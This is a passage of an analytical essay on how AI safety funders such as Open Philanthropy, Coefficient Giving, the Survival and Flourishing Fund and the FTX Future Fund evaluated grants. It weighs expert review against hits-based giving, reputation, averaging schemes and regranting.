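Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about Agent Foundations. It thought there was a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget.

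Open Philanthropy's first reason for giving MIRI any money at all was that it did not fully trust its own assessment of the research. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about it. Even if the research was better than it looked, traditional funders were unlikely to support it. MIRI had also just begun a second agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning, and its research might improve.

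Doubt about an assessment is a reason to fund research if the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Doubt alone isn't enough, because the research could also have been worse than the reviewers thought. A much larger possible gain is plausible for mathematical research, which usually harms nobody when it fails. But Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI. A larger MIRI could therefore have set the field back, so the possible loss was more than the grant money.

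Other reasons had little to do with the papers. Open Philanthropy thought that supporting MIRI would increase the number of thoughtful researchers on AI safety, and that it was useful for some of them to be unusually pessimistic. MIRI had also written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it should receive some support in recognition of this early work.

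The review had also taken up a lot of senior staff time. GiveWell sometimes paid charities a "participation grant" for taking part in an assessment, and MIRI had put in several times as much effort as those charities usually had. Open Philanthropy added that this would not have justified the full $500,000. Still, this reason and the recognition of past work would have applied even if every reviewer had disliked every paper.

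### The 2017 grant and its anonymous reviewer

Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that there was a strong chance it would renew the grant the following year. It planned to reassess more deeply after two years, and would probably want a stronger case for the research before funding it further. But in 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review of "Logical Induction".

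The new paper combined the two ideas that reviewers had found uninteresting separately. "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to respect logical relationships, such as the fact that two contradictory claims cannot both be true. "Asymptotic Convergence" gave a way to learn from patterns, such as the roughly equal frequency of the digits of pi. The simple methods for doing each were incompatible, and Soares considered the new paper, which had the advantages of both, much more interesting than either earlier one.

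The reviewer was a machine-learning (ML) researcher who met three criteria: the person "is interested in AI safety", "is rated as an outstanding researcher by at least one of our close advisors", and "is generally regarded as outstanding by the ML community". Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met these criteria to a comparable extent and was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research.

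The researcher's general reputation is the most independent of these credentials. A reviewer interested in AI safety is more likely to understand why MIRI's research might matter, but also more likely to sympathise with it. An adviser's high opinion of the reviewer is partly more evidence of what the adviser thinks.

Most of the expert advice had not changed, and on balance the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research. But the review had strengthened the case for a weaker claim, that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This fits hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that most grants may fail because a few very large successes can justify the whole portfolio. In 2017 Dewey put the chance that this type of research would be very helpful at only about 10%, but that may well be enough to make it worth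 funding for a donor trying to prevent extinction.

Open Philanthropy gave a second reason for the increase. In 2016, when it had made few grants in the field, it worried that a large one would look like a stronger endorsement of MIRI than it intended. By 2017 it had made several more grants and was less concerned. This reason may have been sensible, but it had no bearing on the quality of MIRI's research.

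### Is one reviewer enough?

Some months later, a philosopher of science criticised the grant on the Effective Altruism Forum. *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy* compared the $3.75 million with starting grants from the European Research Council, which were about €1.5 million. The critic called for a panel of experts to judge MIRI's methods and objectives, and asked why a paper that had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal should carry so much weight. When the critic asked for more information, Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning but did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name.

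The post also contrasted the brief 2017 announcement with the long explanation of the 2016 grant, which was less than a seventh of the size. Defenders answered that the 2017 announcement only needed to update the earlier one, and that annual support had risen by a factor of 2.5. They also argued that a panel suits an established field, but alignment researchers did not yet agree on which questions to study, so there was no obvious group of experts to appoint. The critic replied that experts can still check the methods of an unorthodox project, and that Open Philanthropy could have paid in stages or divided the money among several groups.

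The defenders' argument about experts is weak here. If hardly anybody was qualified to judge MIRI, that was a reason to doubt the enthusiastic review as well as the unfavourable ones. The defenders would have to show that the enthusiastic reviewer understood the work better than the others, and outsiders could not check this without seeing the review. Open Philanthropy had published reviewers' reasons without their names in 2016, so the need for anonymity did not by itself prevent it from publishing this review.

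The critic's case also has a gap, because Open Philanthropy had already consulted twelve reviewers in 2016, eight of them external, which is at least as thorough as many panels. The stronger complaint is that Open Philanthropy then let one private opinion outweigh much of what those reviewers had said. Open Philanthropy could fairly answer that most of them had never assessed logical induction, so the later opinion was evidence about new work.

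The strength of that evidence depends on how many other people Open Philanthropy had asked. With the invented numbers used earlier, one enthusiastic review raises the donor's estimate from 50% to 80% if only one person has read the paper. If ten people have read it independently and only one is enthusiastic, the estimate should instead fall from 50% to about 46%. Open Philanthropy did not say how many qualified people had read "Logical Induction" without becoming excited.

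The reviews substantially affected the size of the grants. In 2016 MIRI received $1 million less than it would have in the first year of the larger grant. In 2017 a renewal at around $500,000 was already likely, so the favourable review can account for at most about $750,000 a year of the increase. But the reviews did not decide whether MIRI would receive a grant in either year. Open Philanthropy's staff had enough other reasons to give something, though they might have refused if the reviewers had found the work incompetent.

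The 2017 grant did depend on other people's willingness to give. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* said that the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what the institute could usefully spend, and that MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. Its other donors could read many of the lukewarm reviews from 2016, but had to rely on Open Philanthropy's account of the enthusiastic one.

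## The case for consulting experts without deferring to them

In 2017 Open Philanthropy let one reviewer's enthusiasm for MIRI's work outweigh much of what a dozen others had said about it. Karnofsky had defended this kind of choice in a 2016 Open Philanthropy essay on "hits-based giving". He wanted funders to find out what experts think and then decide for themselves, and he was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

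### Betting on projects that will probably fail

Karnofsky imagined two grants of $1 million. The first would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The second would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Both would prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he considered them equally promising.

A funder that makes many risky grants is unlikely to see them all fail. If each grant has a 10% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, there is a 35% chance that ten grants all fail, but only about a 0.5% chance that fifty do. Grants on AI risk are less independent, because one mistaken assumption can make many of them fail. For example, if the main threat turned out to be a dictator with an obedient AI, fifty grants for making AI obedient might all do nothing to stop it.

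The comparison also depends on the 10% being right. If the true chance is 1%, the risky grant prevents 50 deaths in expectation and is a tenth as good as the safe one. A funder of vaccine research would eventually notice the mistake, because fifty failures in a row would be very unlikely if each project had a 10% chance of success. A funder of AI risk work can't check its estimates this way, since it never finds out which grants prevented a catastrophe.

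Karnofsky cited historical examples of such bets succeeding. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries that is now commonly credited with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist and feminist, alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, according to the writer Jonathan Eig. Conservative donors spent heavily on long-term legal projects whose success nobody could predict, and may have profoundly changed the American legal profession. Karnofsky was interested in how large these effects were, whether or not they were good. He also thought private donors were well placed to take such risks because they don't have to satisfy voters or make a profit.

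The main argument against deferring to experts is that it steers donors away from neglected projects. If experts agree that a project is good and the evidence for it is strong, another funder has probably paid for it already. A donor who insists on both will tend to enter fields that already have plenty of money. Sometimes the most valuable thing a donor can do is pay for the early work that changes experts' minds, and a donor who waits for their approval will never do that.

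This argument works better in some fields than in others. Experts have long agreed that bed nets prevent malaria, but the programmes that hand them out still need money because the people who use them are poor. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to cost-effective global health programmes, including work on malaria. So Karnofsky's own main donors have not taken expert agreement as a sign that a cause is fully funded.

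Karnofsky also thought it risky to look for work that nobody else will fund, because other funders may have turned it down for good reasons. His remedy was for staff to know a field well enough to distinguish ideas others had missed from ideas others had rightly rejected.

### What the rule on experts requires

Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would find out what experts thought, but would not adopt a conclusion just because they held it. He added that "it would be a bad sign if no experts" agreed with Open Philanthropy's view of a topic. When experts disagreed, he wrote, the organization had to be willing to side with particular ones, after learning enough to see whose arguments best fitted its values and way of reasoning.

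This rule is much easier to satisfy than the standard he applied to the Singularity Institute in 2011, because it requires only one sympathetic expert, and in a large field almost any idea will have one. Suppose each expert independently has a 3% chance of endorsing a given bad idea. The chance that at least one endorses it is about 26% in a field of ten experts, but about 95% in a field of a hundred. The rule could therefore stop a fair number of bad ideas when hardly anyone worked on AI risk, but it will stop very few now.

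It also matters who counts as an expert. Karnofsky meant anybody with "a great deal of experience engaging with a given issue", which could easily include the applicants. In *Expert Philanthropy vs. Broad Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2014) had even suggested that it might make more sense to treat grantees as the relevant experts, because a funder will never know as much about their work as they do. That is probably true of the details, but applicants always endorse their own work, so the rule has no effect unless the funder asks somebody else. The rule also covers only the funder's view of a topic, so a grant could satisfy it even if no expert endorsed the particular grantee.

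Open Philanthropy planned to defer to its own programme officers, the staff who specialise in a cause. Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, compared this with the review panels that government funders often use, in which several experts score each application. He thought panels were excellent for a funder that wants to look fair and avoid poor grants. But applicants learn to write for the panel, and combining many opinions tends to eliminate the unusual choices that produce hits.

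He and Tuna experimented with a "50/40/10" rule for deciding how far to trust an officer. They wanted to understand and feel excited about at least half of the officer's portfolio. For another 40%, they wanted to see how the grants might look very exciting to somebody who knew more. They would defer entirely on the last 10%, as long as the possible harm was manageable. An officer with $50 million to give could therefore spend $5 million on grants whose merits neither of them could see.

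I think this partly answers the objection that a foundation can't know better than the experts, because a good programme officer may be an expert. But Karnofsky admitted that picking the right people is very hard. He also warned that a funder who backs generally impressive people is likely to support those who have already succeeded, in fields that are already popular. That would defeat the purpose of looking for neglected work.

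### What Coefficient Giving kept and changed

After Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it published a shorter version of the essay, *Hits-Based Giving*. This version still includes the two $1 million grants and the argument that well-supported ideas usually have money already. The polio vaccine replaces the conservative lawyers among its historical examples, since the nonprofit March of Dimes funded Jonas Salk's research when many scientists were sceptical of it.

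The new version is more cautious. In 2016 Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy was likely to fail. Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good. It suspects its own estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants in some cases. This is an improvement, because a funder that picks the projects with the highest estimates will tend to pick ones it has overestimated, especially when the evidence is weak.

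Coefficient Giving also looks for people with strong track records. Its investigators forecast a grant's chances of success and track those forecasts over time. It tries to fund only grantees with clear goals, and says it won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like.

That last requirement is difficult to apply to AI safety. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the new alignment nonprofit Resolution says it will use the money to speed up progress, "or to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard." Either result would be worth having, but if both count as success, it is hard to write a forecast that the project could fail to meet. An investigator can still forecast how many researchers Resolution will hire or whether it will prove a particular theorem. Getting those forecasts right would show useful judgement about research organisations,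 but it would be little evidence about the risk of extinction.

Coefficient Giving has removed the sentence about it being a bad sign if no expert agrees, along with a long passage on the danger of intellectual bubbles. It may only have wanted a shorter page, but that sentence was the plainest statement that a lack of expert support should count against a grant. The closest line in the new version, "We don't require conventional validation", means only that investigators can do without such validation.

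### How a grant gets approved in 2026

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* says that a grant investigator usually starts by talking to a possible grantee and writing a short case for senior staff. If senior staff are interested, the investigator typically spends one to three months on the details and then submits a longer case to their manager and senior leadership. A separate funding partner does legal checks before paying, but more than 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage have gone through, so the decision is effectively made earlier. Afterwards the investigator commonly checks in every six months, and most grantees don't have to write formal reports.

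No step requires an outside expert's opinion, though investigators may ask for one. The 2016 rules didn't require one either. Karnofsky and Tuna both had to approve each recommendation, but they could do so without reviews like MIRI's.

The process has since become faster. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work says a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Staff have also shortened their investigations and cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the funding bar.

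In the fastest example, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after first talking to him about it. Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician, won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, in July 2026. His Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from people who build advanced AI (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). Tsimerman had first announced that he would work at OpenAI. He instead founded MAISI with Andrew Critch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, and is still looking for other funders (Jackson, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*).

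The $160 million for Resolution is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) puts it at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit. Resolution was about a month old when it announced the grant. Coefficient Giving, its only initial funder, went from first conversation to confirmation in six weeks, though it usually allows four to six months for complex or multi-year commitments. About two-thirds of the money, $108 million, is a fixed base, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. These two conditions limit the risk that Resolution gets more money than it can use, but neither concerns whether the research is going well.

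### Can a reputation replace a review?

By comparison, Open Philanthropy consulted twelve reviewers before giving MIRI $500,000 in 2016. The initial grant to MAISI is 20 times as large, and the full Resolution grant is 320 times as large. Coefficient Giving may have consulted experts privately about both, since 12 days is enough time to speak to quite a few. Its staff also know far more about AI safety than they did a decade ago. But Coefficient Giving hasn't announced any outside review, and it describes both grants partly in terms of who will lead the work.

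These leaders' reputations do provide some of the information that reviewers once supplied. MIRI's external reviewers had to judge whether its researchers could do difficult mathematics. The committee that awarded Tsimerman's medal has already settled that question for him, and it was probably more independent than a reviewer the funder chose. MIRI's other reviewers, the technical advisers, had to judge whether the mathematics would help with AI risk. The medal provides almost no evidence on that question, because he won it for helping to prove the André-Oort conjecture, a problem in geometry and number theory. When Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI, the machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared it to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", as quoted in BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*.

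Ambrogioni's joke is a bit unfair to MAISI. Tsimerman co-wrote a paper in 2025 on how AI might kill nearly everyone, so his interest isn't new, and Critch comes from an established AI safety centre. The institute also has to persuade professors to spend a semester on an unfamiliar subject, and an invitation from a Fields medallist is hard to ignore. Tsimerman's fame is therefore part of what Coefficient Giving is paying for. It is also evidence of his ability, but it doesn't show that the visiting mathematicians will find anything useful.

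Outside checks may also be scarce after the grant. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that MAISI will, when necessary, skip academic peer review and publish in lecture notes or blogs to save time. Other mathematicians can check a proof in a blog post, but nobody has to. Coefficient Giving would be wise to arrange such checks itself before renewing the grant.

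Irving's reputation is better evidence for his project, because he earned it in the same field. He has been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and previously worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. Resolution's founding team also includes members of the institute's alignment team and Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post to work on alignment. People who have watched them work can say whether they run good projects, but not necessarily whether their theoretical approach can keep up with the AI companies or whether a new organisation can spend $160 million well.

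Some funders hide applicants' reputations. Grand Challenges' *Grant Opportunities* describes a programme that removes names and affiliations for its first panel of reviewers, so that they choose the best idea instead of the most eminent applicant. This wouldn't make sense for MAISI, whose plan depends on who runs it, but it could work for part of Resolution's plan. Coefficient Giving could send the research agenda to two or three specialists without the names. If they found it much less exciting than the investigator did, Coefficient Giving would know that it was mostly paying for the team.

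### Too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving has a practical reason for relying on people it already trusts. It has over $1 billion to commit in 2026 and says a shortage of staff time is the main thing keeping it from having more impact. One new grantmaker can be responsible for tens of millions of dollars in the first year.

Suppose a grantmaker has 200 working days to give away $50 million. It could make 100 grants of $500,000 and spend two days on each, or five grants of $10 million and spend 40 days on each. Large grants therefore let a small staff give away more money and still look into each project properly. This may partly explain why most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from this year.

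But few people can credibly ask for $10 million, and most of those who can are already well known. Karnofsky's ideal grantee was someone with "an unusual perspective and approach that few others appreciate". A medallist and a government chief scientist don't fit that description very well, but MATS did when it was a student side project with five fellows. Checking a group like that might take as long as checking MAISI, even though the grant would be far smaller. A funder limited by staff time will therefore be tempted to skip the small, obscure projects that hits-based giving was supposed to find.

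Other funders are short of time as well. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, TheZvi (2025) says he worked well beyond the required hours evaluating applications for Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising one, so "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable." A well-known name is one of the easiest heuristics to use. Oliver Habryka, quoted in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (TheZvi, 2026), adds that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial. Habryka is promoting his own funding platform, but he is probably right that an evaluator in a hurry is easier to fool.

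Outside experts could take over some of the checking, though staff would still have to find them, brief them and interpret their answers. Coefficient Giving's best argument against consulting them is that it would take time. It thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and that organisations need time to hire and grow. If only three useful years are left, a month's delay uses up about 3% of them. A month-long review would then be worthwhile only if it made the grant more than about 3% better in expectation. A review could easily do that for a new organisation with an untested plan, and the MIRI reviews changed the size of the 2016 grant by much more than 3%. A funder can also avoid most of the delay by paying a first instalment immediately and holding the review before it pays the rest.

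### The risk of an insulated circle

A funder that relies on trusted people may hear only from those who already agree with it, as Karnofsky conceded in the 2016 essay. He and many of his staff belonged to the effective altruism community, and he lived with friends who shared his interest in it. If he asked his friends to stay out of grant decisions, he would lose advice from some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He admitted that it was sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it.

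Open Philanthropy adopted five safeguards:

- Staff would always disclose relevant connections to the people making the decision.
- They would actively look for other viewpoints and the best counterarguments before deciding.
- Key staff would try to understand the most important issues themselves, so that they didn't have to rely on friends and advisers.
- They would ask themselves how their relationships might be distorting their view.
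- They would get input from colleagues without such relationships.

These are sensible habits, but only the search for counterarguments is likely to bring in outsiders. A colleague with no friends among the grantees may still share all their assumptions. None of the safeguards can stop a grant, either. Karnofsky expected that he would sometimes still want to recommend projects that many of his friends supported and outsiders ignored, because he thought refusing them would mean giving up some of the best chances of a hit.

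Outsiders lost one way of checking for favouritism in August 2017, when Open Philanthropy stopped publishing information about personal relationships with the organisations it funded. The internal rules now look fairly strict. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, investigators must update a list of their relationships and financial interests at least once a year. The legal team can then recommend bringing in an independent reviewer or having the investigator withdraw from the grant. These rules should catch somebody who wants to fund a friend or a former employer, but they are not meant to detect whether an investigator shares a grantee's mistaken belief about how AI will develop.

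Coefficient Giving has more recently begun helping to start organisations, which it considers part of its job when it thinks that one should exist and doesn't. An investigator who has spotted the gap, found a founder and discussed the plan will struggle to judge the result impartially, even without any friendship or money involved. The second person who signs off then matters a great deal, and I think an outside opinion would be most useful for these grants.

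Karnofsky had a good general defence of relying on individual judgement. He preferred that people pursue ideas they are excited about, with the better ideas gradually winning support, rather than wait for everybody to agree. This works well when there are many funders, because a good project that one of them rejects can go to another. In AI safety, however, Coefficient Giving probably gave more in 2025 than all the other large funders combined. If its staff share a blind spot, a good project they reject may not find another funder.

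### The record of betting against experts

The historical examples are weaker evidence for hits-based giving than they first appear. Karnofsky acknowledged that they might suffer from survivorship bias, since people remember the Green Revolution and forget the projects that failed. He replied that the examples came from a fairly small pool, because the donors would already have been among the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issues. But even a small group of donors could have made a very large number of failed grants that the examples leave out.

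His argument holds even if most grants fail, as long as the successes are large enough. If a foundation spends $1 billion on 1,000 grants, and one grant saves a million lives while the rest do nothing, the foundation has still saved lives at $1,000 each. But if only one such foundation in 500 ever has a success like that, the whole group has paid $500,000 for each life. A new foundation can't learn from a list of famous successes which of these figures is closer to what it should expect.

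Most of the examples also show donors funding work that others had neglected, not work that experts had examined and rejected. One of Coefficient Giving's own hits is its support for David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Baker was already a leader in protein design when Coefficient Giving made its first large grant to his laboratory in 2017. Traditional funders were reluctant to keep paying for his plan to use machine learning, but hardly anybody doubted his ability. Another hit is its funding of campaigns for farm animals, which philanthropists had largely ignored. It also backed the movement to relax limits on house building, where the opposition it describes came from homeowners and from progressives worried about gentrification. Salk's vaccine is the clearest case of a donor going against scientific opinion and being right.

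Coefficient Giving also names some disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, a genetic technique that might control malaria, have advanced the science but haven't yet saved lives. It also supported campaigns for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, but governments never authorised most of the proposed funding. Coefficient Giving deserves credit for admitting this, but it chose which successes and failures to report, so nobody can work out a success rate from them, and none of them is about AI safety.

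Nobody appears to have published an evaluation showing that Coefficient Giving's grants, or AI risk grants in general, did better when they went against expert opinion. Such a study would need a record of what experts thought when the funder made each decision, and would have to compare the grants those experts supported with the ones they opposed. It would be hard to do for older foundations, since most have no public digital records of their grants, and the records that do exist typically start after 2000.

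Coefficient Giving could start comparing its staff's forecasts with those of outside experts at little cost, because its investigators already record theirs. Before each large grant, it could ask two outside experts to forecast the same milestones, such as whether the grantee will hire the people it needs or prove the result it is aiming for. Within a few years it would know whether its staff or the outsiders had been right more often when they disagreed.

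## The case for spreading the decision over many judges

Coefficient Giving's staff may share a blind spot, and the one reviewer whose opinion helped MIRI so much in 2017 may have been wrong. A donor can guard against both problems by asking several people to judge each application. Funders of AI risk work have tried this in ways that differ mainly in how they handle disagreement among the judges. Some average the judges' opinions, so a project needs fairly broad support. Others let one enthusiastic judge fund a project that none of the other judges want.

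### The 2015 competition

Elon Musk made his first large gift to AI safety in response to expert endorsement. He gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million after AI researchers signed the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, announced on 15 January that most of the money was for technical research.

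The researchers had endorsed the problem but hadn't said who should get the money, so the institute held a competition. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) promised expert review similar to that of the major US science agencies. For an ordinary research project, it worked like this:

1. By 1 March, applicants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV.
2. Reviewers screened the summaries and invited the best applicants to continue.
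3. By 17 May, these finalists sent a proposal of up to 15 pages, which outside experts reviewed confidentially.
4. A panel of scientists met in late June, ranked the proposals and adjusted some budgets.

About 300 teams applied, and roughly a quarter reached the second round, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015). Thirty-seven won grants. The institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports 16 reviewers, $105 million requested and $7.1 million awarded. The largest award, $1.5 million, was for a centre at Oxford under Nick Bostrom.

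The rules were meant to protect unusual work. Reviewers could support a project that would probably fail if success would be important enough, and the institute warned that projects well suited to ordinary science funding would generally be poor candidates for this competition. Open Philanthropy, which sent representatives to the panel meeting, thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already in AI safety. It added $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest. Open Philanthropy had read many of the proposals itself, but in 2015 it largely deferred to the panel on which applicants to fund.

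A panel can only choose among the proposals it receives. First-round reviewers had suggested telling finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing because so little money didn't justify writing a long proposal. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

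Even with a panel, the competition was not independent of the small circle around AI risk. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed that Daniel Dewey, who was highly involved in running the competition, worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Dewey was also a friend of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Five applicants had ties to Bostrom's institute, and MIRI's director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Dewey picked the winners. But a donor who wanted judges unconnected to the applicants would have had trouble finding any who knew the subject.

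### How Tallinn's recommenders divide his money

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates money without requiring its judges to agree. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and an algorithm uses those estimates to allocate the money. In the 2021 round, recommenders specified the value of an applicant's first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value declined in between. In the algorithm, recommenders took turns allocating $1,000 to whichever applicant they valued funding most at that point.

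Suppose Ana and Ben each have $200,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000, and are considering a training course and a mathematics project.

| Next $100,000 | Ana's value | Ben's value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course, first | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Course, second | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Course, third | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Mathematics, first | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Mathematics, second | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Mathematics, third | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

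Ana gives her first $100,000 to the course. Ben now values the next $100,000 for the course at 5 and the first for mathematics at 9, so he chooses mathematics. Both make the same choice again with their second $100,000, so each applicant gets $200,000, even though Ana thinks the mathematics is worthless. If the fund had spent the $400,000 according to the average values, the course would have received $300,000 and the mathematics $100,000.

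Ana's zero could also mean either that she thought the mathematics project was useless or that she thought it was dangerous. The calculation would come out the same. Recommenders in 2021 could not enter negative values, so they mostly had to talk each other out of grants they considered harmful.

Oliver Habryka, who helped build the system, explained another weakness to Chen in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. A recommender might rank a popular organisation low in the hope that somebody else will pay for it, which frees money for the recommender's own favourites. The main protection is that Tallinn, the funder, decides last. He can see what each recommender would do with another million dollars, read their reasoning, and send less money through anybody who seems to be gaming the system.

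This gives Tallinn a good deal of power over the result. In 2025 he had twelve recommenders. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the three on the Freedom Track, set up to look for work that protects people from concentrated power, directed $13.99 million, although the fund had planned on $2 million to $4 million. The three on the Fairness Track directed only $1.8 million. The announcement doesn't explain the gap, but Tallinn's opinion of the recommenders probably had a lot to do with it.

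The 2025 round also included a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's values. It directed $3.58 million, 42% of it to three organisations: the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. FAR.AI got $676,000 from the simulated recommender and about $243,000 from the three human tracks combined. MIRI, by contrast, was due to receive $1.6 million, with 97% from the Freedom Track and nothing from the simulated recommender. Two of the six recommenders on the Main Track helped lead MIRI, so they presumably had to stay out of that decision.

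Of the 88 grants listed, 30 received money from only one track and nothing from the average, totalling about $4.5 million, or 13% of all the money. Averaging might still have funded some of them, because a recommender has less reason to fund an applicant that someone else has already funded. They were not all strange projects either, since one was a grant to MATS, the well-known training programme.

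The reliability of the average recommendation depends on how carefully recommenders examine the applications. According to Habryka, the fund asks every recommender to read every application, though he thinks they should specialise. In 2021, recommenders investigated only some of the applicants. Usually one person spent a few hours on the investigation, and some grants of six or seven figures received very little scrutiny. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender, writes on his blog, TheZvi, that he was short of time in 2025 and gave low priority to training programmes and other indirect work, partly because he expected his colleagues to cover it. That is a sensible division of labour if they do cover it, but in an average his low scores would count as evidence against those programmes.

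An application normally needs a small early grant from one of a group of trusted individuals, called speculators, before the recommenders look at it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Habryka complains that the fund's managers recently barred advocacy groups from these early grants, which by his rough guess delayed between $3 million and $10 million. He has his own platform to promote, but if he is right, a few administrators can limit what a dozen independent judges can do.

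The fund also involves outside donors through matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other people give too. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations. They included almost $1.4 million of MIRI's grant, so the Freedom Track's support alone could not secure the full amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what the recommenders would have supported with a larger budget, so that other donors can use their work.

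### Scored votes

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a smaller grantmaker, averages its managers' scores. One manager investigates the application, writes an assessment and scores it from −5 to +5. The other managers may then read both and add their own scores. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the fund makes the grant if the average exceeds a threshold, probably 2.5 to 3.

With three voters and a threshold of 2.5, an application that everyone scores at 3 passes. One that gets 5, 1 and 0 averages 2 and fails, even though one manager gave it the highest possible score. Unlike in Tallinn's system, a manager's fear of harm can also lower the average. Scores of 5, 5 and −3 average about 2.3, so one worried manager can stop a grant that the other two scored at 5.

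Such a fund can still support unconventional work. Its managers first paid for Robert Miles's explanatory videos about AI safety, through an earlier fund, when other funders were sceptical of communicating technical ideas that way. They now consider this one of their better grants. The average opinion of a few unusual managers can still be unusual, so a field with several small funds can support odd projects even if each fund votes.

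A more serious problem is that the later voters have already read the first manager's assessment. If they have little time, they will probably give a similar score, so three votes may contain little more information than one.

### Regranting and the FTX Future Fund

Regranting gives chosen individuals a budget from which they make grants on their own judgement. A donor may know nothing about a promising graduate student in Zurich, but somebody in the same department might, and a regranter can act on that knowledge without persuading a committee.

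FAR.AI has used experts in a more limited way, to nominate researchers. According to *Grantmaking*, it had $12 million from Open Philanthropy and considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacked the staff to evaluate more. Nominations save time but exclude any researcher whom none of those experts knows.

The FTX Future Fund ran the field's largest trial of regranting. Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the fund in February 2022, and Beckstead, who had left Open Philanthropy, led it. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other long-term causes. More than a hundred regranters were responsible for about $31 million of this. They proposed grants, and the fund's staff checked each one for legal problems, conflicts of interest and possible serious harm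 before paying.

Nobody had time to learn whether the regranters had chosen well. On 10 November 2022, as FTX was collapsing, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and the bankruptcy estate later tried to recover money that grantees had received. In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund had over a hundred people judging grantees, but they all depended on one source of money, which it was not their job to judge. Grantees would have been safer with three or four unconnected donors, even if each had relied on a single grantmaker.

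### Paying people to change a funder's mind

A funder can also invite anyone to argue that its basic assumptions are wrong. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes for this. It had published an estimated 15% chance that, if AI able to do most human work arrived by 2070, people would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe. It offered $500,000 for an argument that moved this figure below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. The fund collapsed seven weeks later, before awarding the prizes.

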